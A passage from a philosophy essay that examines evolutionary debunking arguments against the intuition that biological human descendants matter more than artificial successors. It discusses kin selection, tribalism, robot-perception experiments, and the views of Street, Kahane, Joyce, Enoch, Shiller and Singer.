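Any two humans share more than 99 per cent of their DNA, but this does not show that kin selection produces loyalty to the species, or that it treats all humans as close kin and all machines as strangers. The anthropologist Sherwood Washburn argued in 1978 that this shared DNA made biologists' calculations of relatedness misleading. Dawkins (1979), in *Twelve Misunderstandings of Kin Selection*, included the argument among the most common errors about the theory.

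The error is to forget that relatedness measures only genetic similarity above the population average. Suppose that 90 per cent of people carry a certain gene. A carrier's sister has it with probability 0.95, because she has an even chance of inheriting the same copy and, if she doesn't, a 90 per cent chance of having the gene anyway. A stranger has it with probability 0.90. The sister's probability is above the average by 0.05 out of a possible 0.10, so her r is ½, while the stranger's is equal to the average, so r is 0. These values of r would be the same if 99 per cent of people carried the gene, or 1 per cent.

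Dawkins explains the point by imagining two hereditary types. Universal altruists help any member of the species, and kin altruists help only close relatives. In a population of universal altruists, a few kin altruists will prosper because they receive help from everyone and give theirs mostly to others of their own type. In a population of kin altruists, a few universal altruists will do badly because their help goes mainly to their rivals. So kin altruism can displace universal altruism, but not the reverse.

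The comparison does not change when the alternative to humans is a machine, even though a machine has no human genes. Under natural selection, each gene variant competes with the other variants in the human population, not with machines. A variant that made its carriers sacrifice themselves to stop machines from taking over would save carriers and non-carriers alike. Since only carriers would make the sacrifice, the variant's share of the population would fall, however much everyone gained. In any case, no ancestral population faced such a takeover, so selection could not have adapted people to one.

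Kin selection can produce loyalty to groups wider than the family if the groups are partly isolated. Hamilton considered a population divided into "towns" that exchange few migrants. With one migrant every two generations, average relatedness within a town rises to about the level of full siblings, and Hamilton expected townspeople to be generous to each other and hostile to newcomers. Dawkins adds that townspeople also compete with each other for food, so they may seem generous only compared with how they treat outsiders. If migration stopped, everyone left in the town would be an average member of it, and expecting them to be kind to each other in general would repeat Washburn's mistake.

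The outsiders in Hamilton's model are other humans. Kin selection therefore favours loyalty to one's own family line over others, and under some conditions to one's own town, but it provides no reason to expect loyalty to *Homo sapiens* as a whole. If Premise 1 means that selection directly favoured the kin-favouring intuition, it is almost certainly false.

### Parental feeling beyond its original objects

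The debunker can retreat to the weaker claim that the intuition is a side effect of feelings that evolved for close relatives. Such side effects are common, because selection equips animals with rough rules instead of knowledge of their family trees. Dawkins suggests that a parent bird may follow a rule such as "feed anything that squawks inside your nest", which would explain how cuckoos get other birds to raise their chicks. The same rule could lead a young bird to feed its siblings if it stayed at home until the next brood hatched.

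People also have family feeling for some non-relatives, such as step-siblings, and it could plausibly extend much further. A person who is moved by the children she knows may imagine children of the distant future and feel something similar for them. Affection can also give her a reason to care about later generations without any cue. If she loves her daughter, she has reason to want what her daughter most wants, which will probably include the welfare of the daughter's own children, and so on for each later generation.

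This would explain why people care about future humans at all, and why childless people can care as much as parents. It explains less well why they would care about humans *rather than* artificial minds. Birds raise cuckoo chicks because their parental behavior responds to cues other than descent. If helplessness or a childlike face triggers parental feeling in humans, an artificial child with the right face should trigger it too. Concern passed along a chain of affection need not be limited to biological descendants either, since a daughter who loved an artificial child would pass her mother's concern along to it.

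The debunker could reply that people know the machine is not a descendant, even if their feelings do not distinguish it from one. This belief may restrain the feelings, much as beliefs about kinship seemed to influence helping in the sibling study by Lieberman and colleagues. That is possible, but people would then be excluding the machine because they believe that descent matters, and the debunker set out to explain the origin of that belief.

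### Jaquet's argument from tribalism

A different evolved tendency seems better suited to explaining the exclusion. The philosopher François Jaquet (2022), in *Speciesism and Tribalism*, offers a debunking argument against the belief that humans matter more than other animals. *Speciesism*, in Jaquet's usage, is discrimination based on species membership, and *tribalism* is an evolved tendency to favour members of one's own group over outsiders. The argument has two premises:

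1. Tribalism largely shapes the belief that humans matter more than other animals.
2. Tribalism is an unreliable source of moral beliefs.

It follows that the belief, though not necessarily false, is unjustified to the extent that it depends on tribalism.

To support the first premise, Jaquet describes tribal thinking as a three-step process. People notice which groups stand out around them, use markers such as language or clothing to tell who belongs to which, and then treat insiders and outsiders differently. The groups can be arbitrary. In a 1973 experiment, Michael Billig and Henri Tajfel told participants that they were being divided into two groups at random, then asked them to hand out money. The participants favoured their own group, even accepting smaller payments for its members to keep the other group further behind.

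Attitudes to animals seem to follow the same pattern. Young children in many cultures believe that humans are not animals, and give up the belief only after much schooling. Tendayi Viki and colleagues found that British participants matched animal words such as "wild" with French names more often than with English ones, which suggests that they thought of animals and foreigners in similar ways. People also feel more empathy for abused animals of species closely related to ours. Differences in mental ability cannot explain all of this favouritism, since people refuse to treat severely mentally disabled humans as they treat animals with similar abilities.

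Jaquet gives two arguments for the second premise. The first, an evolutionary argument, is that humans lived for at least 50,000 years in tribes of a few thousand people, where trusting fellow members and being wary of outsiders helped them survive and reproduce whether or not insiders really mattered more. So if tribalism ever produces a true moral belief, it does so by accident. The second is that tribalism contributes to racism, and that people who accept speciesist claims are also more likely to accept racist, sexist and homophobic ones. Someone who believes that evolution generally leads us towards moral truth could reject the first argument and still accept the second.

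The appeal to tribalism's record is the stronger of the two, but it needs a fair count of successes as well as failures. The belief that we owe more to our friends and family than to strangers is an obvious candidate for a success. Jaquet replies that such beliefs probably come from kin altruism and reciprocal altruism, not from tribalism, which serves cooperation in large groups whose members do not know each other. He adds that beliefs about special duties may be unjustified because of how they evolved. The first part of his reply matters for Premise 1 of the argument about successors, because if kin altruism and tribalism are separate mechanisms, a debunker who relies on tribalism is no longer relying on care for kin.

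In *The Speciesism Debate* (2019), the philosopher Jeroen Hopster cautiously welcomed this kind of argument before Jaquet published the version based on tribalism. Hopster considers speciesist intuitions a promising target because they benefit the people who have them whether or not they are true, and because they go together with other prejudices. He was less satisfied with Jaquet's earlier argument that people who love animals but eat them relieve their discomfort by deciding that animals matter little. Hopster objects that this can be only one reason for the belief, and that nobody has measured how much it contributes. He also points out that Jaquet defined the belief differently from Peter Singer, whose attack on speciesism began the debate.

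The objection about measurement also applies to tribalism. Jaquet accepts that tribalism may explain only part of people's confidence that humans matter more, and proposes subtracting the shares due to tribalism and meat-eating. If someone is 90 per cent confident and each cause contributes 30 points, 30 per cent remains. This works only if the shares do not overlap, and no experiment has yet shown how large they are.

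Jaquet was writing about animals, and some parts of the argument apply to artificial minds better than others. The division between humans and machines is salient, and "human" includes people not yet born, so tribalism could explain both why the kin-favouring intuition is so broad and why it excludes machines. But it is harder to call the intuition self-serving in Hopster's sense. People who eat meat benefit from believing that animals matter little, but nobody gains from believing that humans should inherit the earth centuries after their own death. Tribal boundaries can also change, so people who work alongside artificial minds for years might come to see them as members of their own group, and might see humans of the far future, with unfamiliar languages and values, as outsiders. If tribalism is the main cause, the intuition should weaken in such people even though the facts about descent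 stay the same.

### Experiments on humanlike robots

*Anti-Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this extension by asking how people would respond to robots that looked and behaved exactly like humans. In experiments 1, 2, 3 and 5, participants rating a "perfect" robot and those rating a human saw the same pictures of real people, so any difference between the two groups had to come from the label. Ratings in the table run from 0 to 10, except in experiment 6, where they run from 0 to 100.

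| Experiment | Participants | What the researchers compared | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 204 | Comfort with a present-day robot, a "perfect" robot and a human | 4.30, 5.67 and 7.01 |
| 2 | 301 | The same three as pharmacy staff | Comfort: 3.92, 5.35 and 9.11. Consciousness and soul: 0.90, 1.68 and 8.60 |
| 3 | 201 | A perfect robot and a human as staff in a health shop | Service: 5.27 and 6.83. Consciousness, soul, empathy and meaning: 1.72 and 7.01 |
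| 4 | 200 | Viewers of a video arguing that robots cannot have minds, and viewers of one arguing that they can | Comfort with robots as shop staff: 3.88 and 5.11 |
| 5 | 610 | A perfect robot, a supposed human later revealed as a robot, and a human | Service: 5.67, 5.53 and 6.44 |
| 6 | 519 | Perfect robots described with no mention of death, as wearing out naturally, or as dying in radioactive mines | Moral concern: 51.14, 49.49 and 35.32 |

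The label lowered comfort or ratings of service by between 0.3 and 1.5 standard deviations. Its effect on beliefs about the mind was much larger, almost three standard deviations in the second experiment. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that people deny human qualities to robots because robots are not biological, and because doing so makes it easier to use robots for unpleasant work.

The results show that a non-biological origin strongly affects how people respond, even in a shop, a setting the researchers chose because biology should hardly matter there. They are weaker evidence about the kin-favouring intuition, because someone with that intuition accepts that the artificial minds are conscious and still ranks them lower, whereas most of these participants did not accept that the robots were conscious. Their doubts may be a prejudice, as the researchers suppose, but a robot's ability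 to pass as human in conversation does not prove that it feels anything. In the third experiment, the difference in service ratings disappeared once the researchers accounted for how alive the robot seemed and whether it seemed to have a mind. The fourth experiment is consistent with this, since people persuaded that robots could have minds became more comfortable with them. However, they were no less worried about their jobs or safety, and more worried that robots would blur the line between humans and machines.

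The fifth experiment comes closest to measuring a moral conviction. Two days beforehand, participants said how far they agreed with statements such as "Morally, robots will always count for less than humans". Among the 65 per cent who scored higher on this scale, those who rated a perfect robot gave lower ratings than those who rated a human. The rest showed no significant difference. A general belief about the moral rank of robots is therefore correlated with people's reactions to particular robots, though the correlation doesn't show which causes the other. When the researchers first presented the robot as a human and revealed the truth afterwards, participants gave low ratings regardless of their score on the scale, perhaps because they disliked having been deceived.

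The sixth experiment is the most useful to the debunker. Participants who read that the robots died in radioactive mines rated their ability to understand harm at 40, compared with 47 when the description did not mention death. They also showed much less moral concern for the robots. Dying in a mine is no evidence of a simpler mind, so something other than the truth was influencing these judgments. But that influence has little to do with kinship. It resembles the discomfort of people who love animals and eat them, and it would also operate in a species that had no feeling for its relatives.

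None of the six experiments covered descendants or the question of who should inherit the world. Surveys could separate the possible causes more directly by telling respondents that all the candidate successors are conscious and live equally well, then varying one feature at a time. If care for kin is a cause, respondents should prefer their own great-grandchildren to other people's, and that preference should weaken for later generations. If tribalism is a cause, their answers should depend on whether the artificial minds share their language and loyalties. Asking about humans grown from synthetic DNA, who would have no ancestors, would show whether people care about descent or only about being human.

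### What the debunker has to change

Premise 1 needs revising. Hamilton's rule explains care for close relatives, but the kin-favouring intuition covers strangers' descendants at any distance, and selection for helping relatives would not directly produce such broad concern. A more defensible premise would be that the intuition comes from evolved favouritism towards relatives and group members, which imagination and culture extend to the whole species. This keeps an evolutionary cause in the argument and fits the evidence better, though the evidence for the extension to artificial successors is still indirect.

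The revision makes Premise 2 harder to defend. Before, the debunker had to show that one process, kin selection, operates independently of moral truth. Now the debunker must show the same for tribalism, the spread of parental feeling and any cultural influence. Culture is the least certain of these, because traditions of concern for posterity contain arguments as well as habits, and some people may have been persuaded because the arguments were good.

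Calling the intuition a side effect does not help the debunker either, because a side effect of a reliable capacity may be reliable too. Jaquet quotes an analogy from the philosopher Michael Huemer, who points out that our ancestors gained nothing from seeing the stars. Their eyes evolved for seeing things on earth, but also let them see the stars, which are really there. The debunker therefore has to argue that favouritism towards kin and group was never a way of perceiving moral facts, even when it was directed at the helper's own children.

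## How an evolutionary explanation can undermine a moral belief

Even if evolved favouritism towards relatives and group members explains why people think human descendants matter more than artificial successors, this alone does not make the belief unjustified. Every belief has causes, including a biologist's belief in natural selection. The debunker still has to show that these particular causes are off-track (premise 2) and that a belief with off-track causes needs support from elsewhere (premise 3).

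### Kahane's schema and the genetic fallacy

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gave arguments of this kind the form in which philosophers usually discuss them:

- *Causal premise.* X explains someone's belief that p.
- *Epistemic premise.* X is an off-track process.
- Therefore, that person's belief that p is unjustified.

Kahane's simplest example is someone whose belief came from a coin flip. On some theories, she may be justified in holding it as long as she doesn't know its source. Once she learns about the coin, she has an *undermining defeater*, which is a reason to stop relying on the basis of a belief but not a reason to think the belief false. The defeater doesn't justify her in believing the opposite, because the coin flip may have given her a true belief.

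To undermine a belief, a cause that doesn't track the truth must also rule out any influence that does. If Einstein had had more musical talent, he might never have taken up physics, but that is no reason to doubt relativity.

Kahane contrasts debunking with the speculation that a painful skin disease, said to cause self-loathing, gave Karl Marx his views on alienation. Even if it did, Marx's critics would still need to find flaws in his reasons. Dismissing his theory because of the disease would commit the *genetic fallacy*, which confuses the causes of a belief with the reasons for it. The disease might even have led Marx to look for good reasons that then kept him convinced. Many moral beliefs, however, rest only on an intuition, so a critic can decide whether to trust them only by asking where the intuition came from.

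Someone who favours human successors because of an argument about what each generation owes its ancestors is therefore in Marx's position, and the debunker has to answer that argument. But if premise 2 is true, someone who simply finds it obvious that descendants matter more is like the person with the coin.

Derek Parfit drew a weaker conclusion from evolutionary explanations. He held that explaining why people would rather have had a pain in the past than face one in the future leaves open whether this attitude is justified. The explanation only rules out arguing that the attitude must be justified because everyone has it. Kahane replies that when a belief is supported only by an intuition, debunking the intuition leaves the belief with no support, and he asks why anyone would look for a new justification after losing their only reason for thinking the claim true. In the case of successors,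 there is good reason to look, because a great deal depends on the claim and philosophers have already proposed other justifications for it.

Others think even this careful use of origins is a mistake. Chappell (2018), in *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters*, accuses Parfit himself of the genetic fallacy, for accepting elsewhere that certain causes would cast "grave doubt" on whether moral beliefs are justifiable. Philosophers also disagree about non-moral beliefs. Joshua Schechter notes that someone who learns an irrelevant factor helped cause her belief seems obliged to hold it less firmly, but he adds that Adam Elga defends a very different view.

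### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Kahane assumes that natural selection is off-track about morality and leaves the defence of this claim to others. The best-known defence is Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Street begins with judgments common to many cultures, including that we have reason to promote a family member's interests and that we have greater obligations to our own children than to strangers. People could conceivably have judged the reverse, but creatures who took kinship as a reason to harm someone would have attacked their own young and soon died out.

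Street thinks that selection influenced our moral judgments indirectly, rather than through genes that encode them. She thinks it acted on simpler tendencies, such as the pull a bird may feel towards feeding its chicks, or a chimpanzee's sense that a threat to its young demands a response. These tendencies then influenced what our ancestors judged once they could speak and reflect. If we had evolved more like lions, males might often have felt called upon to kill offspring that weren't theirs, and human morality would presumably have been different.

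Realists have to explain how these pressures relate to moral truths that are independent of our attitudes. Street argues that if there is no relation, we are like people who set out for Bermuda and let the wind and tides steer the boat. They may arrive, but only by luck. A realist might reply that moral reflection lets us steer. Street answers that we can only test moral judgments against other moral judgments, so if selection distorted nearly all of them, we would be correcting distorted judgments with others that are just as distorted.

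The realist can instead say that selection favoured ancestors who recognised moral truths. On this *tracking account*, people believe that they have special obligations to their children because they do have them, and because recognising this helped their ancestors reproduce. Street prefers an *adaptive link account*, on which a judgment is useful because it connects a situation with a response, much as a reflex connects touching a hot surface with pulling the hand away. Ancestors who judged that they should care for their offspring tended to do so, and therefore left more descendants. This explanation works equally well whether the judgment was true or false.

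The adaptive link account is simpler because it doesn't require independent moral truths. Street also finds it clearer. An animal that doesn't notice a fire may burn to death, but moral truths pose no such physical danger, so the realist has to explain why perceiving them would help anyone survive. The tracking account also makes it a remarkable coincidence that the truths people grasped were ones it would have been useful to believe anyway. And it doesn't easily explain evolved tendencies that many people now reject, such as treating members of an out-group worse, since few realists would say that this tendency evolved because outsiders really deserve less. The debunker's revised first premise relies on the same tendency, so this part of Street's case bears most directly on successors.

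Some philosophers still defend tracking. Artiga (2015) argues in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that the three main objections to it fail. *Scientific Unity in Street's Darwinian Dilemma* answers the point about simplicity by noting that a realist can use tracking to explain both moral judgments and judgments about evidence, whereas some antirealists need a separate account for each. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* compares morality with mathematics. An explanation of mathematicians' beliefs would be incomplete if it left out their recognition of mathematical truths. Likewise, if people sometimes recognise moral truths, a purely scientific explanation of moral beliefs would be incomplete.

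Even a successful tracking account would give little support to the kin-favouring intuition. Ancestors who failed to see that they should feed their children lost them, so selection could conceivably have favoured seeing this. But no ancestor encountered an artificial mind, so selection had no opportunity to make people good at comparing the worth of descendants with that of artificial successors.

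Realists who identify moral facts with natural facts can more easily explain how our ancestors could have perceived them, because natural facts have effects. Street replies that this only postpones the problem. If goodness is identical to some natural property regardless of anyone's attitudes, people still have to judge which property it is, and evolved attitudes will influence that judgment. In *Good as Usual* (2025), Timothy Williamson defends the view that we know many moral truths that don't depend on our minds, and answers Street's criticism of one group of these realists. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026), Clarke-Doane objects that even if Williamson is right, knowing as a matter of fact what we ought to do does not settle what to do. If so, someone could learn that artificial successors are objectively just as good as descendants and still have to decide which to favour.

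### Joyce on the idleness of moral facts

Richard Joyce's argument, which Kahane sets beside Street's, concerns the human capacity to make moral judgments at all. Levy and Levy (2020) summarise the hypothesis behind it in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science*. Cooperation benefited our ancestors in the long run, but selfishness often brought a greater immediate benefit. People who saw cooperation as morally required found it easier to resist the temptation to be selfish, so the capacity to think in moral terms spread.

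Joyce observes that the evolutionary history of our moral beliefs "nowhere presupposes that the beliefs in question are true". By contrast, it would be hard to explain why our ancestors were good at noticing lions without mentioning lions. Because the explanation of our moral beliefs doesn't need facts about right and wrong, Joyce concludes that we have no grounds for those beliefs one way or the other. Street uses similar premises to argue against realism, but holds that we can have moral knowledge. Kahane cites Darwin's remark that if humans had evolved to live as hive bees do, unmarried women would regard killing their brothers as a sacred duty.

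An explanation of the kin-favouring intuition also leaves out moral facts. It refers to relatives, tribes and rivals, but not to any greater value that descendants might have.

Showing that moral truth played no part in causing an intuition isn't enough to undermine it. Tomorrow's sunrise plays no part in causing today's belief that the sun will rise, yet the belief is justified. The earth's rotation produced the past sunrises on which people base the belief, and it will also produce the next one. A belief can therefore be reliable without being caused by the fact it concerns, as long as something connects the two. The debunker also has to show that no such connection exists between the intuition and moral truth.

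### Insensitivity and coincidence

Mogensen (2014), in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, notes that most of the debate is about whether it matters that evolution has not selected for true moral beliefs. It is easier to agree that no such selection has occurred than to say exactly why this is a problem.

One proposal is that an evolutionary explanation undermines a moral belief by showing that we would have held it even if it had been false. In *Evolutionary Debunking of Normative Realism*, Pellegrino (2017) considers a case in which a hypnotist who knows nothing about French weather makes a man, Jones, believe that it rained in France today. It did rain, but Jones would have believed this even if it hadn't. Similarly, a debunker can say that people with our evolutionary history would still have favoured descendants if artificial successors had mattered just as much.

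This comparison is hard to apply to basic moral truths, because they do not seem to vary with circumstances. If descendants do matter more, that is probably a necessary truth, so "if it had been false" describes an impossible situation, and it is hard to say what people would believe in one. The probabilistic form of the argument avoids this difficulty. A pupil who is unsure whether 17 × 24 is 408 can ask how likely a classmate would be to write "408" if it is and if it isn't, even though the answer could not have been different. In the same way, someone unsure whether descendants matter more can ask how likely people would be to have that intuition if it is true and if it is false.

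A belief can be justified even if the person would still hold it were it false. For example, a mother is surely justified in believing that nobody replaced her son overnight with an exact double, although she would believe this even if somebody had. So the fact that people would have had the intuition even if it were false shows that the intuition is poor evidence, but not that everyone who relies on it is unjustified.

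Pellegrino defends realism against debunkers by arguing that moral truths depend on non-moral facts, so most of our moral beliefs, if true, would also be true in any world much like ours. Evolution would have misled us only in worlds very different from ours, such as one in which humans behaved like lions or bees. This reply works well for beliefs that almost any humanlike creature would hold, such as that parents should look after their children. It works less well for the kin-favouring intuition, because people who grew up working alongside artificial minds might well not have had it. If descendants really do matter more, people very like us could easily have got this wrong.

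Street's own argument is that natural selection gave people feelings that helped them reproduce, and that it would be an astonishing coincidence if those feelings also matched an independent moral truth. David Enoch, a realist who answers this argument, accepts in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism* that realists need to explain how we have access to moral truths.

### Third-factor replies

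Enoch's answer is called a *third-factor* reply because it explains why moral beliefs match moral truths by citing something connected to both, as the earth's rotation is connected to both the sunrise and the belief about it. A similar reply could be made about kinship.

1. Caring for one's children is good.
2. Selection favoured ancestors who were disposed to care for their children.
3. This disposition leads people to believe that caring for their children is good.

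Therefore, selection led people to a true belief, although nobody had to detect its truth. Given the first step, the match is no coincidence.

Published versions start from different values. Enoch assumes that survival is good. Skarsaune, in *Darwin and Moral Realism*, assumes that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad for the person who feels it. Ancestors who took pleasure in nutritious food, sex or their children's welfare pursued these things more vigorously and left more offspring. People also tend to judge that what gives them pleasure is good. If pleasure is usually good, selection produced both the value and the belief in it. If it isn't, Skarsaune argues, many or most of our beliefs about value are false, and realists can accept this because in that case everyone should. Erik Wielenberg's version concerns rights. He holds that the mental capacities that allow creatures to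 believe they have rights also give them those rights.

These replies are fairly convincing about care for children, but none of them supports the belief that biological descendants matter more than artificial successors. Skarsaune's assumption implies that it is good for a mother to see her daughter flourish, but it implies the same for a mother who takes pleasure in the flourishing of an artificial child. It also has little to do with the distant future, since nobody alive today will be there to enjoy it. On Wielenberg's view, artificial minds with the relevant capacities would have the same rights as humans.

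Enoch's assumption that survival is good is less clear, because it doesn't specify whose survival. If the survival of any creature with a good life counts, then so does the survival of artificial minds with good lives. If only human survival counts, the assumption favours humans from the start. A third-factor reply would have to assume that descent itself makes a successor more valuable, which is the claim in dispute, to explain why the kin-favouring intuition matches the truth.

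Even the version about caring for children can be accused of begging the question, since people believe the first step partly because of the evolutionary process whose reliability is in doubt. *Moral Lottery* (Chappell, 2011) quotes a passage in which Street compares realists who merely insist that they see the moral truth with people who insist, without evidence, that they have won the New York Lottery. There are countless coherent moral outlooks, and most must be wrong.

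Chappell (2012), in *Knowing What Matters*, replies that lottery tickets deserve equal odds because chance picks the winner, but chance did not determine what is right, so nobody has to start by treating "pain is good" as being as likely as "pain is bad". Chappell also cites Parfit's example of a despot who demands proof that a clock is right but forbids any assumption about the time. Nobody could provide the proof, but this would not show that the clock was wrong.

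This reply seems sound against a sceptic who doubts all of morality at once, but it is less helpful against someone who doubts a single moral belief and shares the rest. If a visitor questions one clock in a house full of clocks, the owner should check it against the others rather than use its own reading to show that it is reliable. Similarly, a defender of human successors may assume that caring for children is good, because the debunker presumably agrees. Assuming that descent adds value would be circular, because that is the belief in question.

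### Whether kin selection is a special case

A third way to describe the defect is that we have no independent reason to think our moral judgment is reliable. The philosopher Katia Vavova argues that if "independent" means setting aside every moral belief, nobody can provide such a reason. But nobody can show that the senses are reliable without trusting the senses either, so this standard would rule out most knowledge, not just moral knowledge. Vavova thinks debunkers need to give us good reason to believe that we are *mistaken*, and that they can't do this without assuming something about what morality is like.

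The same issue came up in an Effective Altruism Forum thread that the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller started after listening to a September 2022 podcast. Miller found debunking very persuasive and complained that philosophers ignored the details of particular selection pressures. A philosophy student answered that the details were irrelevant, because the argument would be the same for any causal story about moral intuitions. Chappell said he held the same view. Miller called it "a very puzzling position". He said we would have good reason to trust our intuitions if selection had favoured accurate, inclusive models of all sentient beings as worthy of moral concern, but good reason to distrust them as impartial guides if kin selection made people overweight their own children's well-being.

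Miller's examples partly support Chappell. To call a model of sentient beings "accurate" because it treats them all as worthy of concern, Miller must already believe that they are. Chappell makes the same criticism of Parfit, who distrusted some kinds of evolutionary influence more than others. Chappell argues that Parfit needed a reason, independent of which moral views are correct, for thinking that selection would mislead us, and that no such reason exists.

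Evolution seems to be an unreliable source of beliefs that favour one's own kin or group. Suppose that selection leads the members of each of ten tribes to believe that their own tribe matters more than all the others. If how much a tribe matters doesn't depend on who is judging, at most one of the ten beliefs is true, so at least nine are false. This holds whichever tribe matters most, and even if they all matter equally. Selection for avoiding fire doesn't have this problem, since members of all ten tribes can truly believe that fire is dangerous.

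Even if all human societies agreed that humans matter more than machines, their agreement would be weak evidence, because they all belong to the favoured side. Judges from the same school might likewise agree that its orchestra played best. If artificial minds evolved by copying themselves and competing, they would probably come to favour their own descendants too, and at most one of the two populations would be right.

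A defender of the preference for biological descendants can avoid this objection by claiming only that humans have more reason to favour human successors, and that artificial minds have more reason to favour artificial ones. These claims are consistent, just as two mothers can each have special reasons to care for their own child. But the defender then no longer claims that descendants matter more from everyone's point of view, and has to explain why shared descent gives humans a special reason to favour them.

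The independence version therefore holds up best, provided that the debunker gives positive grounds for distrust and doesn't demand a proof of reliability that starts from no assumptions. Miller is right that the details matter, because some evolved processes lead the same person to contradictory verdicts on the same question and others do not. Premise 3 is also more plausible in this version. Someone who learns that her belief comes from a process that produces contradictory verdicts needs other support for it, whatever she may be entitled to assume about morality in general.

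### Doubts about the evolutionary evidence

All of this assumes that evolution explains the belief. Kahane admits that the usual evolutionary explanations are a long way from complete, but thinks the debunker needs only some such explanation to be true. If random genetic change rather than natural selection had produced a moral disposition, its origin would be even more like a coin toss. However, Isserow argues in *Evolutionary hypotheses and moral skepticism* that a debunking argument is only as strong as the evidence for its evolutionary hypothesis, and she finds that evidence far from compelling.

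Levy and Levy object that Street chose convenient examples and could equally have mentioned widespread beliefs that bring no obvious reproductive advantage. One is the belief that we should safeguard the interests of future generations, which they doubt kin selection can explain. They add that models of kin selection explain how animals behave, not what they believe. Hamilton's rule also sometimes predicts conflict between parents and their offspring rather than cooperation.

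Levy and Levy point out that attitudes to slavery and to the standing of women have changed within centuries or even decades, far too quickly for genetic evolution to explain the change. Norms about harm and fairness also differ widely between societies. They therefore regard culture as the main influence on the content of morality. A debunker could try to challenge cultural influences too, but people who learn from others may pay attention to consistency and evidence, so cultural learning may be somewhat sensitive to the truth.

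In *The evolution of moral belief*, Dale (2022) defends a more modest evolutionary hypothesis, that natural selection gave humans a general ability to acquire norms, together with innate biases that make some norms more likely to catch on. If so, we would expect norms to vary between cultures. A study of food taboos in 78 cultures found that meat was by far the most common target, although the details varied. Dale suggests that an evolved disgust at meat, a frequent source of infection, explains the pattern, while local history explains the details. Nepotism works similarly, because a positive bias towards relatives leads people to form beliefs that favour them. Dale accepts that the causal premise must be weakened to the claim that natural selection explains most of our moral beliefs to a significant extent, rather than all of them completely.

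This model suits the kin-favouring intuition better than Street's does. Dale suggests that people may have an innate reluctance to harm members of their own group, while their culture determines who belongs to it. An innate bias towards insiders could then combine with a culture that counts all humans as insiders. Evolution would explain only why people favour *some* group, while culture would explain why that group includes a stranger's descendants in the year 10,000 but not artificial minds. If the cultural part of the explanation is not off-track, the debunker can at most reduce people's confidence in proportion to the evolutionary part, as Kahane allows when evolution only partly influences a belief.

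Even if good arguments led people to extend their concern from the tribe to the species, those arguments may not give much support to the preference for biological descendants. If people came to care about distant strangers because strangers can suffer and flourish as we do, the same reason would apply to conscious artificial minds.

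## Whether the argument spares impartial ethics

Natural selection may also have helped to produce concern for anyone who can suffer or flourish. This is awkward for people who attack the preference for biological descendants in order to defend artificial successors. They usually welcome such successors because the successors' lives would be good and they think it doesn't matter whose lives they are. If evolution discredits that impartial view along with the preference for descendants, they lose their usual reason to welcome any successors, artificial or biological.

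These debunkers therefore need a *local* debunking argument, which undermines some moral beliefs and spares others. Street's argument is *global*, because it threatens all moral beliefs if moral truth is independent of our attitudes.

### Shiller's case for artificial replacement

Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that humanity should bring about its own extinction once it can create artificial creatures with much better lives. Shiller assumes that we will be able to build minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness and the capacity for love, but without the defects evolution gave us, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.

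The argument begins with a claim that most people accept: we should not benefit ourselves if future generations would lose far more than we gain. This seems true even when our choice determines which people will exist, as it does in climate policy. Shiller thinks that anyone who accepts this claim should also accept the *Future Beneficence Principle*: we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when we can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who they will be.

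A critic might accept a duty not to make the future worse but deny any duty to make it better. Shiller replies that these duties are hard to separate when our choices determine who will exist. Whatever we choose, no future person ends up worse off than they would otherwise have been. So the duty not to make the future worse can only be a duty not to choose less well-being over more, which is the same as a duty to choose more over less.

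Humans use land, energy and raw materials that could support artificial creatures with better lives. If the creatures also use these resources more efficiently, the principle favours replacing humans with them. Under Shiller's proposal, humanity would dwindle over several generations, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. Shiller does not propose to force anyone or to encourage suicide, and people could still have a right to bear children. Shiller leaves open whether replacement is a duty or just "the good and decent thing for us to do".

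He answers three objections. The first is that some human imperfections give life depth, and he replies that designers could build those imperfections in. The second is that medicine could perfect humans instead. He replies that this would probably be harder than starting afresh, and that human bodies would still need more resources. The third is that human beings add to the world's diversity, and he replies that a small number of them would be enough.

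Shiller finds our attachment to our own species understandable but doubts that it has a strong justification. He compares it to bias in favour of one's own sex or race. The comparison holds only if species membership is as irrelevant as race, which a defender of human successors will deny. Shiller does not explain the attachment in evolutionary terms, but a debunking argument could support his charge of bias.

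The same argument could also undermine Shiller's own premises. He needs to know that love, health and happiness make lives better, and that the well-being of beings who don't yet exist gives us reasons to act. He acknowledges that sceptics may take his conclusion as a reason to reject one of his assumptions.

### Universal benevolence as a product of reason

*The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (de Lazari-Radek and Singer, 2012) is the best-known attempt to protect impartial ethics from evolutionary debunking. It starts from a problem raised by the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. He thought that reason supports *universal benevolence*, the principle that the good of one individual counts as much as the equal good of any other. He also thought that reason equally supports *rational egoism*, the view that each person has reason to promote only his own good. The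 two principles conflict when helping others means giving up some of one's own good, and Sidgwick could find no way to choose between them.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer think evolutionary explanations break the tie. Like Street, they hold that evolution can explain why people believe they have more reason to help their own children than strangers, whether or not that belief is true. They say the same of the belief that one's own interests come before those of strangers.

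Universal benevolence, by contrast, would have been a handicap, because people who acted on it would sometimes have sacrificed themselves for strangers. Cosker-Rowland (2019), in *Local Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, quotes de Lazari-Radek and Singer's biological evidence, including Dawkins's view that universal love makes no evolutionary sense. Even Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson, who think that selection can favour traits that benefit groups, expect it to produce kindness within groups and nastiness between them.

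If selection did not favour universal benevolence, something else must explain why people believe in it. De Lazari-Radek and Singer suggest that the belief is a by-product of reason. Our ancestors benefited from reasoning because it solved practical problems, but the ability was not limited to those problems. Creatures that could reason well enough to survive could also grasp things that did not help them survive, such as advanced mathematics and perhaps some moral truths.

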